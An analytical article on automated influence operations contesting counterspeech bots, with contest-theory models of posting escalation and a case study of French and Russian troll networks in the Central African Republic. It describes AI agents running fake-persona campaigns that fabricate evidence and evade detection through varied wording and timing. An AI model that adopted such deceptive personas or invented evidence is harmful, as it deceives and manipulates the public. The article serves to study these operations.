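# Influence bots against counterspeech bots: escalation when both sides automate persuasion in public forums

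## Influence bots, counterspeech bots and the people who read them

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion in a target public, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, companies and contractors all run such operations. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) defines them as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". Meta, Facebook's parent company, enforces its rules against a narrower practice it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts work together while misleading others about who they are. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the networks the company has disrupted came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135.

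An influence bot is a software-run account that posts to serve an influence operation. The word "bot" alone is neutral. Bots do much of the upkeep on Wikipedia and Reddit, and Ng (2026), in *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, objects to definitions of "bot" that include malice, since people can use the same automation for good or bad purposes.

Counterspeech is a public reply meant to rebut or discourage a harmful or false message, without removing it. Definitions differ on borderline cases. The Dangerous Speech Project, an American research group, counts only direct responses to a particular piece of content, which excludes what it calls counternarrative, such as a feminist essay that answers no one in particular. Most research on counterspeech concerns hate speech, but The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech* notes that volunteers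 also take on disinformation and state propaganda, sometimes at risk of retribution. A counterspeech bot is software that finds harmful or false messages and answers them automatically.

Either side can give the work to an AI agent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write more of it) that can operate software and pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, reports that agents handled every stage of some 2026 campaigns, from opening the fake accounts to coordinating their messages.

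In an invented example, an influence bot called Marta K. comments under a local newspaper's post about a vaccination van, claiming that the van made several children ill in the next village. A contractor two countries away set the bot running in the spring and has not looked at it since. Its profile has a photograph of a woman of about fifty and two years of posts about her garden. Within a minute, a health charity's counterspeech bot replies that the district hospital has admitted no such children, and links to the hospital's statement. The influence bot answers that hospitals always deny these things and that an invented niece was one of the children. When the charity's bot asks which clinic treated the niece, the influence bot changes the subject to who paid for the van. About four hundred people read the thread that evening without commenting.

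### From copied slogans to conversation

Ten years ago, software could not have sustained Marta's side of that thread. *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), a survey of research up to that year, describes spambots that generated noise, sleeper accounts left almost unused for years until a political event, and troll bots that harassed activists. Bots were already being used on opposing sides, and the survey also cites the *New York Times* writing of "a battle among political bots" on Twitter in 2016. But these programs worked mainly by repetition. When hundreds of accounts post the same sentence at the same hour, they leave a pattern that chance cannot explain, and platforms built their detection systems to look for it.

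The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind many fake American accounts in 2016, needed staff to sustain conversations, and its reach stayed narrow. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) report in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency may also have wanted to sow distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout would not detect.

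The Russian software package Meliorator produced fake personas in bulk. An editor at the state broadcaster RT organised its development, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up the organisation that managed the accounts. A tool named Faker supplied photographs and brief biographical details, and the accounts then amplified one another or posted messages that matched their supposed interests. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports more than a thousand fake profiles. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced the search of 968 accounts.

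Language models automated most of the work that staff still did. One instruction now yields a thousand differently worded comments, without the duplicate text that gave old botnets away. A model with a stored record of past comments can keep the account's character consistent for months, and it can read and answer the comment above. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports tests of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on ordinary hardware. The models kept a consistent political voice across many topics. They followed their assigned ideology more closely when the exchange took the form of a rebuttal, which is awkward for anyone planning to argue with such accounts.

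Text now costs very little to produce. A whole campaign costs more, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has established how much more. Operators still need accounts that survive a platform's checks, and these are bought and sold. Meta reported finding roughly 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was ageing for later use. It found them through its work on fraud, but at least one influence network in the same report also seems to have bought profiles from account farms.

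The same 2026 study describes four levels of automation in influence operations. At the lowest, people use a model to draft and translate. At the second, they still largely direct a set of distinct personas, and at the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to what gets attention. The highest level is a speculative system that revises its own intermediate goals. Meta found generative AI in every network it described in August 2026, though sometimes only in a profile picture, and had not yet seen agents used extensively at scale. In October, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms in operation. They expect mixed teams of people and models to come first.

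It is disputed whether the new accounts are harder to catch. Varied wording and irregular posting times can defeat detectors that look for synchronized activity. Meta replies that behavioural and technical signals still expose the networks, no matter how well the posts are written. But its evidence comes only from the networks it caught, so it cannot show how many it missed.

### What each party wants

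The attacker may want a particular belief to spread, or may want a minority view to look common. Sometimes the attacker only wants people to stop believing any source, which the Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, observes is an end in itself for various adversaries. Some attackers might even welcome exposure, since news of the manipulation can confuse people as much as the manipulation would have. A contractor wants to satisfy the client, who may be content with a large number of posts. These aims matter to anyone considering counterspeech bots, because a thread that readers recognise as two bots arguing could serve an attacker who only wanted to create doubt, even if all the rebuttals are correct.

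Human counterspeakers mostly write for onlookers rather than to convert the person who wrote the post. *Counterspeech*, a research review by Buerger (2024), reports that most of those she and her colleagues interviewed aim to reach the hundreds or thousands of people watching. By that standard, a reply works if it keeps some of those people from joining in or prompts more counterspeech.

Those watchers are bystanders, people who read an exchange without taking part in it. They come to follow the news and see what their neighbours think, and they mostly want to avoid abuse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, call them the most crucial group in size and influence. Many bystanders dislike hateful posts, but other people can mistake their silence for tolerance. Bystanders get arguments from a comment section, and a rough idea of how many people hold each view. Influence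 bots falsify that count, and so does a counterspeech bot that passes for a person, even when everything it writes is true. How automated replies affect bystanders is far from settled. Wang and colleagues showed people replies from their own counterspeech bot, Civilbot. Good replies encouraged some readers to take part and gave others a reason to leave the job to the bot. Poor replies put some readers off and provoked others into stepping in themselves.

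Platforms have a reason to tolerate fake accounts, which can inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, but they lose business if a forum fills with so many bots that people leave. Schroeder and colleagues, in the paper on swarms, therefore expect platforms to calibrate the amount of synthetic activity rather than eliminate it. Meta removes networks for deceiving people about who they are, whatever they post, so a counterspeech network with invented human identities would break the same rule as the influence bots it answered.

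Changing a hateful poster's mind through counterspeech is difficult, but Buerger's review treats it as possible. That possibility disappears when the poster is an influence bot, because its operator chose the position beforehand and does not consider the replies as arguments. The operator may still use them as data. An adaptive system can drop wording that drew a good rebuttal and keep wording that did not, so Marta's software might learn to leave out the niece.

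The two sides can win over readers and influence the ranking system that decides what readers see. Platforms rank posts and comments partly by how much activity a post attracts. Ng lists the ways bots exploit this ranking, including well-chosen posting times, hashtags and posting in large quantities. An Israeli commercial operation that Meta removed in 2026 used clusters of automated accounts to write relevant comments under its own main accounts so that more people would see those accounts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Members of #jagärhär, a Swedish volunteer counterspeech group with thousands of members, also plan their commenting to take advantage of Facebook's ranking.

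Every automated reply therefore puts an argument before readers and adds to the activity around the post it answers. If the formula counts a rebuttal as a sign of interest, the charity's bot in the invented thread could out-argue Marta in every exchange and still enlarge her audience.

### Escalation in volume, in tactics and in places

Escalation means that, over time, the number of posts grows, tactics become harsher or more deceptive, or the contest spreads to more places. Each can happen without the others, so a contest that looks calm on one measure may be escalating on another.

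Wages and fatigue limit how much human writers can post. In 2022, a pro-Russian operation paid people to comment under fake identities, but comments supporting Ukraine or opposing the war typically outnumbered theirs, according to a Good Morning America report on Meta's findings. Automation loosens these limits for both sides, but more replies do not necessarily bring proportionately more protection. Ng simulated a network in which some bots spread falsehoods and others corrected them. Adding correcting bots delayed the point at which most of the simulated people went over to the false side, but with diminishing returns.

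Tactical escalation means that accounts adopt more deceptive or aggressive tactics, such as inventing an eyewitness, forging a document, impersonating a newspaper, or turning from argument to harassment. The sides are unequal here from the start, because a counterspeaker that also invents a person has given up what it was defending. Spread to new places includes spread to other countries and languages as well as to other platforms and groups.

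Meta calls Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, the most persistent it tracks. By late 2024 the campaign relied on volume, trying to place large numbers of crude advertisements aimed mostly at Germany, France and Israel. Meta's systems usually blocked them before anyone saw them. In late January 2026 the daily activity stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which had an upcoming election. Meanwhile the organisations behind it, a public relations company called the Social Design Agency and a state-linked body called ANO Dialog, were running smaller and more careful campaigns elsewhere. One used a young woman's persona, probably AI-generated, to address the Armenian diaspora in Germany. Another asked Moldovans leading questions through a fictitious research institute, then advertised the answers as statistics.

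Doppelganger's volume faltered while its deceptions grew more elaborate and the list of countries longer. Meta attributes the change to years of defensive pressure, which it says also reduces the quality and reach of what the operators produce. Both claims may be true. The case shows a real state-linked attacker adapting to an automated defence, but that defence consisted of blocking and removal. Nobody was using bots to answer Doppelganger's posts, and an attacker might respond quite differently to counterspeech.

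### Where the evidence has to come from

There is no fully documented public case of a state's influence bots meeting automated counterspeech bots. Covert operators do not publish their logs, and platforms release selected examples. Even the effect of one side's bots on opinion has proved hard to determine. The 2020 survey found little research that tied bots to large effects offline, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats the influence of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

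The nearest cases each contain a part of the contest.

| Case | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A formal model of nearly free posting | Two automated sides, and the conditions under which their replies multiply | Observations; the result depends on the assumptions |
| French and Russian fake accounts in the Central African Republic | Two covert operations confronting each other before a real public | Automated argument, and an open counterspeaker |
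| CounterCloud, a demonstration project | Software that found opposing articles and wrote the answers | An automated opponent answering back |
| The AI-run networks of 2026 | Real operators using agents on live platforms | Automated counterspeech |
| Capture the Narrative, a competition | Rival bots fighting over one election | A real electorate |
| Counterspeech experiments | Measured effects on people | An influence bot that keeps replying |
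| Bots on Wikipedia and in forums for AI agents | Machines responding to machines over many turns | A campaign to persuade a public |

Studies of readers' trust are relevant to how exchanges between influence bots and counterspeech bots might affect the people who read them. Bots on either side would also have to get past the platforms' own measures. Openly labelled defensive agents, which would answer influence bots without posing as people, are still only a proposal.

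## A model of the contest when posting costs almost nothing

Economists call a competition a contest when the rivals pay for their efforts whether or not they win. Examples include two parties buying advertisements before an election and two neighbours hiring lawyers over a strip of land. In 1967 the American economist Gordon Tullock argued that monopolies cost society more than the usual analysis allowed, because firms use up most of the monopoly's profit competing to get it. The Tullock formula, which dates from 1980, sets each contestant's chance of winning equal to its own effort divided by the total effort of all contestants. *An Introduction to Contests* explains that when the prize can be divided, the same fraction gives each contestant's share.

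Suppose readers of a comment section see posts more or less at random, so that a side writing 30 percent of the posts gets 30 percent of the attention. An automated influence operation and an automated counterspeech operation then compete in a Tullock contest. The model uses no observed data, and the dollar figures in the example are invented. It can show whether each quantity rises or falls when posts get cheaper, but it cannot predict how many posts a real forum would receive.

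### Two sides in an empty forum

Let V be the value in dollars that each side puts on having all the attention, and c the cost of one post. Start with a forum where only bots post. If the attacker posts x times and the counterspeaker y times, the attacker's gain is

V · x/(x + y) − c · x

One more post raises the attacker's share by about y/(x + y)². Posting pays as long as that extra share is worth more than c, so the attacker stops when V · y/(x + y)² = c. The counterspeaker stops when V · x/(x + y)² = c. Both conditions can hold together only if x = y. Substituting x for y gives V/(4x) = c, or

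x = y = V/(4c)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own volume. Corchón derives it in *The theory of contests* as a special case of a formula for any number of contestants.

Each side makes V/(4c) posts at a price of c each, so it spends V/4, and the two together spend half of V whatever a post costs. If the price falls from a dollar to a cent, both sides post a hundred times as much, but their spending and their shares of the attention stay the same. Both would be better off if they agreed to post once each and split the attention for almost nothing.

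The two sides' costs per post may well differ, since a counterspeaker has to check what it publishes and an attacker does not. Dividing one stopping condition by the other shows that the ratio of the two sides' posts is the inverse of the ratio of their costs. A side whose posts cost twice as much therefore writes half as many as the other and gets one third of the attention. Both sides still spend the same amount, 2V/9 each in this case.

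Total spending rises with the number of rivals. With N equal contestants it is (N − 1)/N of the prize, so five operations in one forum would spend four fifths of V. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) restates this rate and adds that it falls when each further unit of effort costs more than the last. If costs rise with the square of volume, two sides spend a quarter of V instead of half. A platform that catches accounts faster the more they post would impose rising costs of this kind.

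### Adding the people

Now suppose that people also write h posts and, for simplicity, that h stays the same whatever the bots do. Let V = $100,000 and h = 100,000.

A lone attacker gains V · x/(x + h) − c · x and stops when V · h/(x + h)² = c, which gives

x = √(V · h/c) − h

At c = $1 the square root is 100,000, so x is zero. The first bot post would cost one dollar and win a hundred-thousandth of the attention, also worth one dollar, so the attacker has no reason to run bots. At c = $0.01 the square root is 1,000,000, so the attacker posts 900,000 times and its posts make up 90 percent of the feed. It pays $9,000 for attention it values at $90,000.

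Suppose a counterspeaker joins with the same costs and the same V. Each side now stops when V · (x + h)/(2x + h)² = c. If T is the total number of posts, this becomes T² = (V/2c) · (T + h), or T² = 5,000,000 × (T + 100,000), whose positive solution is about 5,098,000. Subtracting the human posts and halving the rest gives about 2.5 million posts for each side. The attacker's share falls from 90 percent to 49 percent, and the human share falls from 10 percent to 2 percent.

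Most of the escalation happens in the first few moves. If the sides take turns, the counterspeaker's best response to 900,000 posts is about 2.16 million. The attacker's best response to that is 2.49 million, and after this the volumes barely change. As Corchón points out for the two-party case, a side's best volume rises with the opposition it faces, then falls. Here the turning point is 2.5 million opposing posts, including human ones, and below that level more opposition makes the attacker post more.

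This matters for a counterspeaker with little money. A charity that can spend only $1,000 can buy 100,000 posts. The attacker's best response is to increase its own posts from 900,000 to 1.21 million, which gives it 86 percent of the feed instead of 90. The people's share drops from 10 percent to 7. Driving the attacker out altogether would take V/c opposing posts, or ten million in total. The counterspeaker would have to pay $99,000 for 9.9 million of them, and people would be writing one post in a hundred.

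| Cost per post | Who runs bots | Bot posts | Attacker's share | Human share | Spent on bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Nobody | 0 | 0% | 100% | $0 |
| $0.01 | The attacker | 900,000 | 90% | 10% | $9,000 |
| $0.01 | The attacker, and a charity with $1,000 | 1.3 million | 86% | 7% | $13,100 |
| $0.01 | Both, without a budget limit | 5 million | 49% | 2% | $50,000 |
| $0.001 | Both, without a budget limit | 50 million | 50% | 0.2% | $50,000 |

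The result hardly changes if the counterspeaker wants only to reduce the attacker's share, not to gain attention for itself. If it values each percentage point the attacker loses as much as the attacker values keeping it, the counterspeaker posts 2.4 million times, the attacker posts 2.5 million times, and people are again left with 2 percent. A counterspeaker that wants readers to hear from other people should not post at all, because every post it adds lowers the human share.

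The rise and fall in the best response depends on Tullock's formula. *Difference‐Form Persuasion Contests* examines formulas in which persuasion depends on the difference between what the two sides spend instead of the ratio. Under one of them, each side's best spending does not depend on the rival's, so the attacker would not escalate in response to a counterspeaker. Nobody has established which formula describes a comment section.

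### When the replies are automatic

Each side decides how much to post by comparing the cost of a post with its benefit. But software instructed to answer every hostile post makes no such comparison. The important quantity is then the reply ratio, the average number of replies that one post draws from the opposing side's bots.

At a reply ratio of 0.8, a hundred posts draw 80 replies, those draw 64, those draw about 51, and the exchange dies out. The total per original post is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The total rises steeply as the ratio nears 1, reaching 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Above 1, the sum has no limit. At a ratio of 1.2, a single post grows to about 225 posts after twenty rounds, which bots that answer within seconds complete in a few minutes. Growth continues until the budget runs out or something else stops it, such as a platform's limit on how often an account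 may post.

The two sides can reply at different rates, but the product of their ratios of replies per opposing post has to stay below 1 to prevent runaway growth. Either side can therefore restrain the exchange by replying less often. If the charity's bot answers only every other hostile post, the influence bots would have to write more than two replies to each answer before the exchange could grow uncontrollably.

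Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, described the arms budgets of hostile countries in the same way in the 1930s. In his equations x and y are the two sides' levels of armament, or here their posts per day:

dx/dt = k · y − a · x + g

dy/dt = m · x − b · y + f

The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change. Each side increases its effort in proportion to the other's (k and m) and reduces it in proportion to its own (a and b). Richardson attributed the reduction to fatigue and expense. The constants g and f represent what each side would do unprovoked. The race settles at a fixed level if a · b is greater than k · m, and otherwise it grows without limit.

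Suppose an attacker starts 1,000 new threads a day, the counterspeaker starts none, a and b are both 1, and k and m are both 0.8. The attacker's output then settles at 2,778 posts a day and the counterspeaker's at 2,222. The total is 5,000 posts a day, or five for each original post, as before.

In Richardson's version, a and b are smaller for bots than for human writers because bots do not tire. If a and b each fall from 1 to 0.7, their product drops to 0.49, below the 0.64 that k and m produce, and a stable exchange becomes explosive even though neither side has become readier to reply. Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. That was a strong assumption about governments, but it is a fair description of a bot with a fixed reply rule. A spending limit in the software restores the restraint, so whether two automated sides settle down may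 depend on whether someone set a limit beforehand, and at what level.

### Tired readers

So far V has stayed the same however full the forum gets. Suppose instead that readers tire and leave, and that every post, whoever writes it, takes one cent off the value of the whole audience. At ten million posts nobody is reading. (How quickly real readers tire is a question for experiments.)

The attacker now gains its share of a smaller prize, minus the cost of its posts. With T posts in all, that is x/T × (V − 0.01T) − 0.01x, which simplifies to V · x/T − 0.02x. Fatigue therefore has the same effect as doubling the price of a post. Each side cuts its volume from 2.5 million posts to about 1.25 million. The audience's value falls from $100,000 to about $74,000, and each side makes about $23,100 after costs.

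If both then halved their posting, each would make about $33,800. If only one did, it would make $19,200 and the other would make $38,300. Each side does better by posting more, whatever the other does, up to a volume that leaves both worse off than if they had both posted less.

This happens because neither side bears all the damage it does. An extra post destroys a cent's worth of attention, but its author held only 48 percent of that attention and so loses less than half a cent. The rival and the human writers lose the rest. Herders who share a pasture overgraze it for the same reason. The counterspeaker also overuses the shared attention, and the accuracy of its posts doesn't change the calculation.

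### Could rivalry inform the readers?

These formulas treat all posts alike, and no rebuttal can settle a question. Another branch of economics, on persuasion, reaches more hopeful results because it considers what the messages reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies several senders who each choose what information an audience will receive, roughly as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer do when they decide which forensic tests to order.

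They find that, in general, competition can leave the audience either better or worse informed. They also identify the condition under which rivals always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants. Roughly, each sender acting alone must be able to bring about any possible outcome that is more informative. Useful facts then come out if one side gains from revealing them. If the defence would benefit from the jury knowing more, it orders the test, and the prosecution cannot undo the result.

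Other models give similar results. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) finds that competition tends to increase the information revealed when messages are verifiable and senders can choose any kind of evidence. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), senders compete to have their proposals chosen, and each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, with full disclosure in the limit. People behaved somewhat like this in a laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021). Two senders together revealed more than one did, and the receiver earned more, but the senders did not reveal everything.

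Under these assumptions, the charity's bot would link to the hospital's statement about the vaccination van, the claim about sick children would fail, and readers would be better informed than if nobody had argued. But senders in these models cannot falsify a test result, whereas an influence bot can fabricate evidence, such as a story about a niece. The models' audience also knows who is speaking and what that speaker wants, which an influence operation tries to conceal. Finally, the audience takes in everything it receives. An attacker who can bury the hospital's statement in a feed of five million posts does not need to refute it, because most readers will never see it. The counterspeaker can then no longer inform those readers by acting alone, so Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fails.

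### Troll farms and other rivals

Denter and Ginzburg (2024), in *Troll Farms*, model voters deciding whether to support a government that may or may not be competent. Each voter receives a message that could be a genuine report or the work of a troll farm, a group of coordinated fake accounts, and cannot tell which. The farm doesn't know whether the government is competent. It can only replace genuine reports with imitations, choosing how many imitations to send to each type of voter and which way they lean.

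A pro-government troll farm's best strategy is to send favourable messages to the government's opponents and unfavourable ones to its supporters. The unfavourable messages help the government by making genuine bad news less credible, since a supporter who knows that trolls are spreading complaints can discount a true one. This offers another explanation for why a single troll farm often posts on both sides of an issue, which researchers usually interpret as an attempt to sow conflict.

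Better independent reporting helps the troll farm, because the more reliable real reports are, the more persuasive a fake one can be. For example, a voter might need to be 60 percent sure that the government is competent before supporting it. If news bad enough to lose that vote is twice as likely under an incompetent government as under a competent one, Denter and Ginzburg's formula implies that the voter supports an incompetent government half the time. If such news is ten times as likely, the figure rises to 64 percent. Polarisation hurts the farm, because people with strong views need stronger evidence to change their vote.

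Denter and Ginzburg's model does not include a rival farm or a counterspeaker. Still, their result is awkward for a charity that wants to fill a forum with accurate posts from ordinary-looking accounts, since those posts would make such accounts more valuable for trolls to imitate. The result applies only to sources that trolls can mimic, so it would not cover a reply whose origin readers can check.

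*How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2024) models two rival news sources that repeatedly choose between factual news and misinformation. Misinformation attracts more attention now but lowers a source's credibility later. When one source spreads more of it, the other is likely to follow, so the model describes an escalation in tactics. Only the loss of credibility restrains the sources, and credibility recovers slowly. If the public's memory carries over nine tenths of a source's score at each step, one false story lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and the source needs seven truthful stories to make up half the loss. But every source in the model starts with a perfect score, so an influence operation could escape the penalty by dropping a discredited account and opening another, which an established newspaper cannot do.

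*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how ruling groups would shape public opinion if shifting it took resources. A single ruling group does best by keeping the public evenly split, because it can then easily tip the majority whenever its own plans change. When two groups alternate in power, the rival can also easily tip an even split, so each group has a reason to build a majority too large for the other to find worth overturning.

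Cheap persuasion removes that option. Suppose each group values getting its way at 1, and shifting a fraction d of the public costs k · d². The rival will pay to move opinion by at most √(1/k). At k = 100 that is ten percentage points, so a 60 percent majority is safe. At k = 10 a majority needs about 82 percent to be safe, and below k = 4 even a unanimous public can be swung back. In Kunievsky's long-horizon simulations, low costs accordingly lead both groups back to an evenly divided public. The model, however, has the groups take turns and move opinion directly, so it doesn't estimate how many posts a shift would take or show whether posts could produce one.

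Starting opinion matters more in simulations of rival bots. In *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), bots supporting two minority stances, which began with about 14 and 13 percent of the simulated population, needed to outnumber the majority's bots roughly four to one to match their influence. A Tullock contest can represent this handicap by counting each of one side's posts as a quarter of the other's. With the example's V, one-cent posts and an otherwise empty forum, Corchón's formulas then give 1.6 million posts for each side, fewer than in an even contest, and the weaker side gets 20 percent of the attention. It could get an equal share by posting four times as much as its rival, but the gain would not be worth the cost.

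Several bots can also exactly cancel one another's effect on people's long-run beliefs, under a condition derived in *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026). In *Modelling opinion dynamics under the impact of influencer and media strategies* (2023), influencers can win followers by moving to extreme positions, and well-chosen responses by other influencers or the media can prevent opinion from fragmenting further. Neither result accounts for the burden on people who have to read past the cancelled messages.

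### Where the formulas part from a real forum

The step from posts to attention is the weakest in the contest model. Because platforms rank posts, a million comments at the bottom of a thread may reach fewer people than one at the top. The step from attention to opinion is also uncertain. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) estimated how far bots shifted average opinion in several Twitter debates. Bots supporting Donald Trump outnumbered those opposing him, but the estimated shift did not correspond to their numbers. In the Brexit data, where most bots opposed Brexit, the estimated effect was close to zero.

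People set the budgets, and they do not spend as the equilibrium predicts. *Over-dissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments* (2012) describes overspending as a robust laboratory result, with contestants sometimes paying more in total than the prize is worth. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that contestants who overrate the effect of their own effort can produce the same outcome, although very high overconfidence lowers effort instead. An influence contractor has an incentive to encourage such overconfidence in its client. Half of V might therefore underestimate what two sides would spend.

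On the other hand, some operators may want only a limited share of the feed. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2018), in *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests*, attribute the usual conclusion, that a larger prize draws more effort, to an assumption about contestants' preferences. In the standard model, contestants trade effort for share at the same rate however much they already hold. That assumption doesn't fit a contractor who needs only a respectable number of posts for the monthly report and gains nothing from the last ten percent of the feed.

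The model also assumes that both sides want a share of the attention. An attacker may instead want people to give up on the forum, in which case the counterspeaker's posts help the attacker as much as its own do. Acting alone, this attacker would need about five million posts, at a cost of $50,000, to push the human share down to 2 percent. Once the counterspeaker joins in, the attacker can get the same result for $25,000.

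## French and Russian fake accounts in the Central African Republic

On 15 December 2020, twelve days before a presidential election in the Central African Republic, Facebook removed two networks of fake accounts that had spent most of the year arguing with each other about the country. One favoured France, the former colonial power, and the other favoured Russia, which had been sending the government weapons and military instructors since 2018. *More-Troll Kombat*, a report published the same day by the network analysis company Graphika, calls the episode the first documented case of trolls confronting other trolls directly and at scale. Facebook had exposed more than a hundred networks by then, but Gleicher and Agranovich (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*, wrote that the company's investigators had never before found two campaigns actively engaging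 with each other.

Two hidden operations, one French and one Russian, answered each other in front of a real public, but people ran the accounts, not bots. Many of the pro-French posts were counterspeech, though the people who wrote them pretended to be Africans.

### Who ran the accounts

Facebook linked the pro-French network to "individuals associated with French military" but did not attribute it to the French government or to the military as an institution. Graphika offers no evidence that either was involved. The French defence ministry told the news agency AFP that it could not "at this stage" attribute responsibility, according to Benoit and Lauras (2020) in *Troll Crackdown Exposes France-Russia Rivalry in Africa*.

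Facebook linked the Russian accounts to people associated with past Internet Research Agency activity, and to earlier operations that it had attributed to entities associated with Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin was the Russian financier who founded the agency and the Wagner mercenary group, though at the time he denied founding either. Graphika uses "French" and "Russian" as shorthand for these links, without implying that either government ordered the operations.

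| | French network | Russian network |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 84 | 61 |
| Pages | 6 | 29 |
| Groups | 9 | 7 |
| Instagram accounts | 14 | 1 |
| Accounts following the Pages | about 4,700 | about 263,000 |
| Group members | about 1,400 | about 29,000 |
| Advertising | none listed | about $38,000 |

These are Facebook's figures. Graphika reports 63 Russian accounts, which was Facebook's count before it revised the number in January 2021. Both networks also worked in other countries and had much of their following there. The most popular Russian page, with over 140,000 followers, was about southern Africa, and the only French page with more than 150 followers was about Mali.

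The gap was wider still within the Central African Republic. A Russian-run page devoted to President Faustin-Archange Touadéra had 50,000 followers, while the most popular French creation, the group "Anti fake news Centrafrique", had 34 members. Jendoubi (2020) counts about 122,000 Facebook users in the whole country in *Les réseaux sociaux centrafricains à l’aube des élections*, a study for the French armed forces ministry. If all the Touadéra page's followers had been real residents, they would have made up two in five of those users, which is hard to believe. Some probably lived abroad, and Graphika warns that operators can inflate such numbers. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes the Russian network as still early in building its audience.

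### Fake fact-checkers

The French operation began in Mali in 2018 and reached the Central African Republic in early 2019. At first its accounts posted about subjects such as European aid and the national army's progress, and occasionally commented on Russian mining and mercenaries.

On 30 October 2019, Facebook removed three networks connected to Prigozhin's organisation. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, reports that the one covering the Central African Republic and five other countries had 35 accounts and 53 pages, with about 475,000 followers and $77,000 in advertising. Within three weeks, the French operation was focused almost entirely on Russian trolls. On 19 November, a new YouTube channel called Bangui Square, named after the capital, released a video of a Russian in a fur hat paying for a news article. The next day, the operators gave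 one of their fake accounts a photograph of Muhammad Ali and used the account to open the "anti fake news" group. The group's first post warned that 2020 would bring a resurgence of false information.

For a few weeks the French had slightly more accounts in the country than the Russians, who had lost most of theirs. Between January and March 2020 the Russian operation created more than 40 new accounts and pages. Graphika thinks the Russians were more likely replacing what Facebook had taken down than responding to the French build-up, though the creation dates alone might suggest an arms race of the kind Richardson described.

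### From rival posts to an alleged trap

Graphika divides the confrontation into four phases. In the first, both operations posted their own material in Facebook groups where Central Africans discussed politics. The Russian accounts mostly shared posts from the operation's pages, several of which posed as news outlets. The French accounts shared one another's memes and links to news sites. In the group Graphika uses as its example, posts from either side typically got one like or none.

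In the second phase, the French and Russian accounts replied to each other directly. When a Russian page posted an article claiming that French-speaking Africa was moving closer to Russia, a French account called it propaganda, and a Russian account answered that the critic was contradicting the truth. Each side correctly accused the other of being foreign trolls. Both sides also used cartoons. A Prigozhin mining company had sponsored a children's film in which a bear from the north saves an African lion from hyenas. The French operation replied with a cartoon about the making of the film, featuring a drunken Russian manager and a blonde animator who did not know where the country was.

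Some of the exposures required investigation. Martin Kossipé, the main French persona, pointed out that one pro-Russian page had a Russian telephone number and that an account promoting it used a stock photograph. In October 2020 a Russian account used a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, to discredit a claim that Russia had shipped a billion dollars in cash to the country. The operator posted screenshots as proof but overlooked that they showed the browser's time in Cyrillic.

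In the third phase, which is harder to explain, the rivals began sharing each other's posts, and at least four French accounts became Facebook friends with at least three Russian ones. They may have wanted to look open-minded or to watch each other more closely. Graphika also considers the possibility that it was a joke.

The only evidence for the fourth phase comes from a fake account. On 15 May 2020, a Russian persona named Eric Humez wrote that Kossipé had sent him a private message inviting him to join a team of pan-African journalists. He complained that the team's list of Africa's enemies had then shrunk to Russia alone. If the story is true, the French operators either mistook Humez for a local writer or tried to trap a Russian troll. The phases also overlap. Kossipé was exposing supposed Russian pages in January, and the Russian exposé with the Cyrillic timestamp came five months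 after the alleged trap.

### What escalated and what did not

The evidence for escalation in volume is weak. The Russian surge has another explanation, and the French added only four new accounts, pages or groups in the weeks after the 2019 takedown. The Russian network of 2020 had fewer followers and had spent less on advertising than the one it replaced, although the two covered different sets of countries. Graphika gives examples of the exchange but does not count replies over time, so no reply ratio can be calculated for this case. The quarrel did not clearly spread to new platforms either. The French operation was already using YouTube and Twitter as well as Facebook in November 2019, before the Russians had rebuilt their network.

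The French and Russian operations both used stolen profile pictures, crude national stereotypes and false accusations. French accounts reversed and recoloured a photograph of Russian military medics landing in Kyrgyzstan, then claimed it showed a thousand mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. They also added an armed white man to a picture of Congolese gold miners. A Russian account posted a letter, probably forged, on the notepaper of the United Nations mission. The letter alleged that France used the mission to arm militias in exchange for "money, diamonds, gold or organs". Graphika concludes that the two operations grew more alike the longer they went on.

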